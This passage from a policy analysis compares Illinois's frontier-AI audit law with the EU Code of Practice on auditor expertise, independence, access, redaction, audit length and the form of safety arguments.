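Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, but the law does not name any standards for AI safety, such as AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations that METR's staff helped to write. An auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not have to assign a minimum number of them to the audit, so accountants could do most of the work. The EU Code is more specific, requiring evaluators to have expertise in the particular danger and experience testing models.

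The rules on independence are also unclear in places. Illinois bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would disqualify a firm. The Code rules out evaluators that depend financially on the developer but does not specify how large a fee creates dependence.

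Illinois auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The law does not expressly give them the right to test a model or interview employees. Companies may make them work on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Security can justify such limits, but they make it harder to check a detail later, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found.

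The two systems differ most in what the government sees. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. In Illinois, the auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and they also get a redacted version if they request access. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials therefore have to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence they haven't seen, much as readers of METR's reviews do.

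Illinois sets no minimum time for an audit. The Code suggests at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most model tests. METR had ten weeks to review Anthropic's pilot report and still verified little of what the company told it. If a company released a model every month, a yearly audit could cover a dozen release decisions, and the law does not specify how many of them the auditor must examine in detail.

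Neither European nor American law prescribes a form for the safety argument, so developers may write in prose, draw a diagram or spread the argument across several documents. Illinois requires certain summaries in a machine-readable format, which helps software find information but does not show how a conclusion follows from the evidence. Leaving the form open is reasonable while nobody has shown which form helps reviewers find the most errors. A regulator could still ask for a one-page list of the main claims, the evidence for each and the remaining doubts, so that an auditor with four weeks would know where to start.
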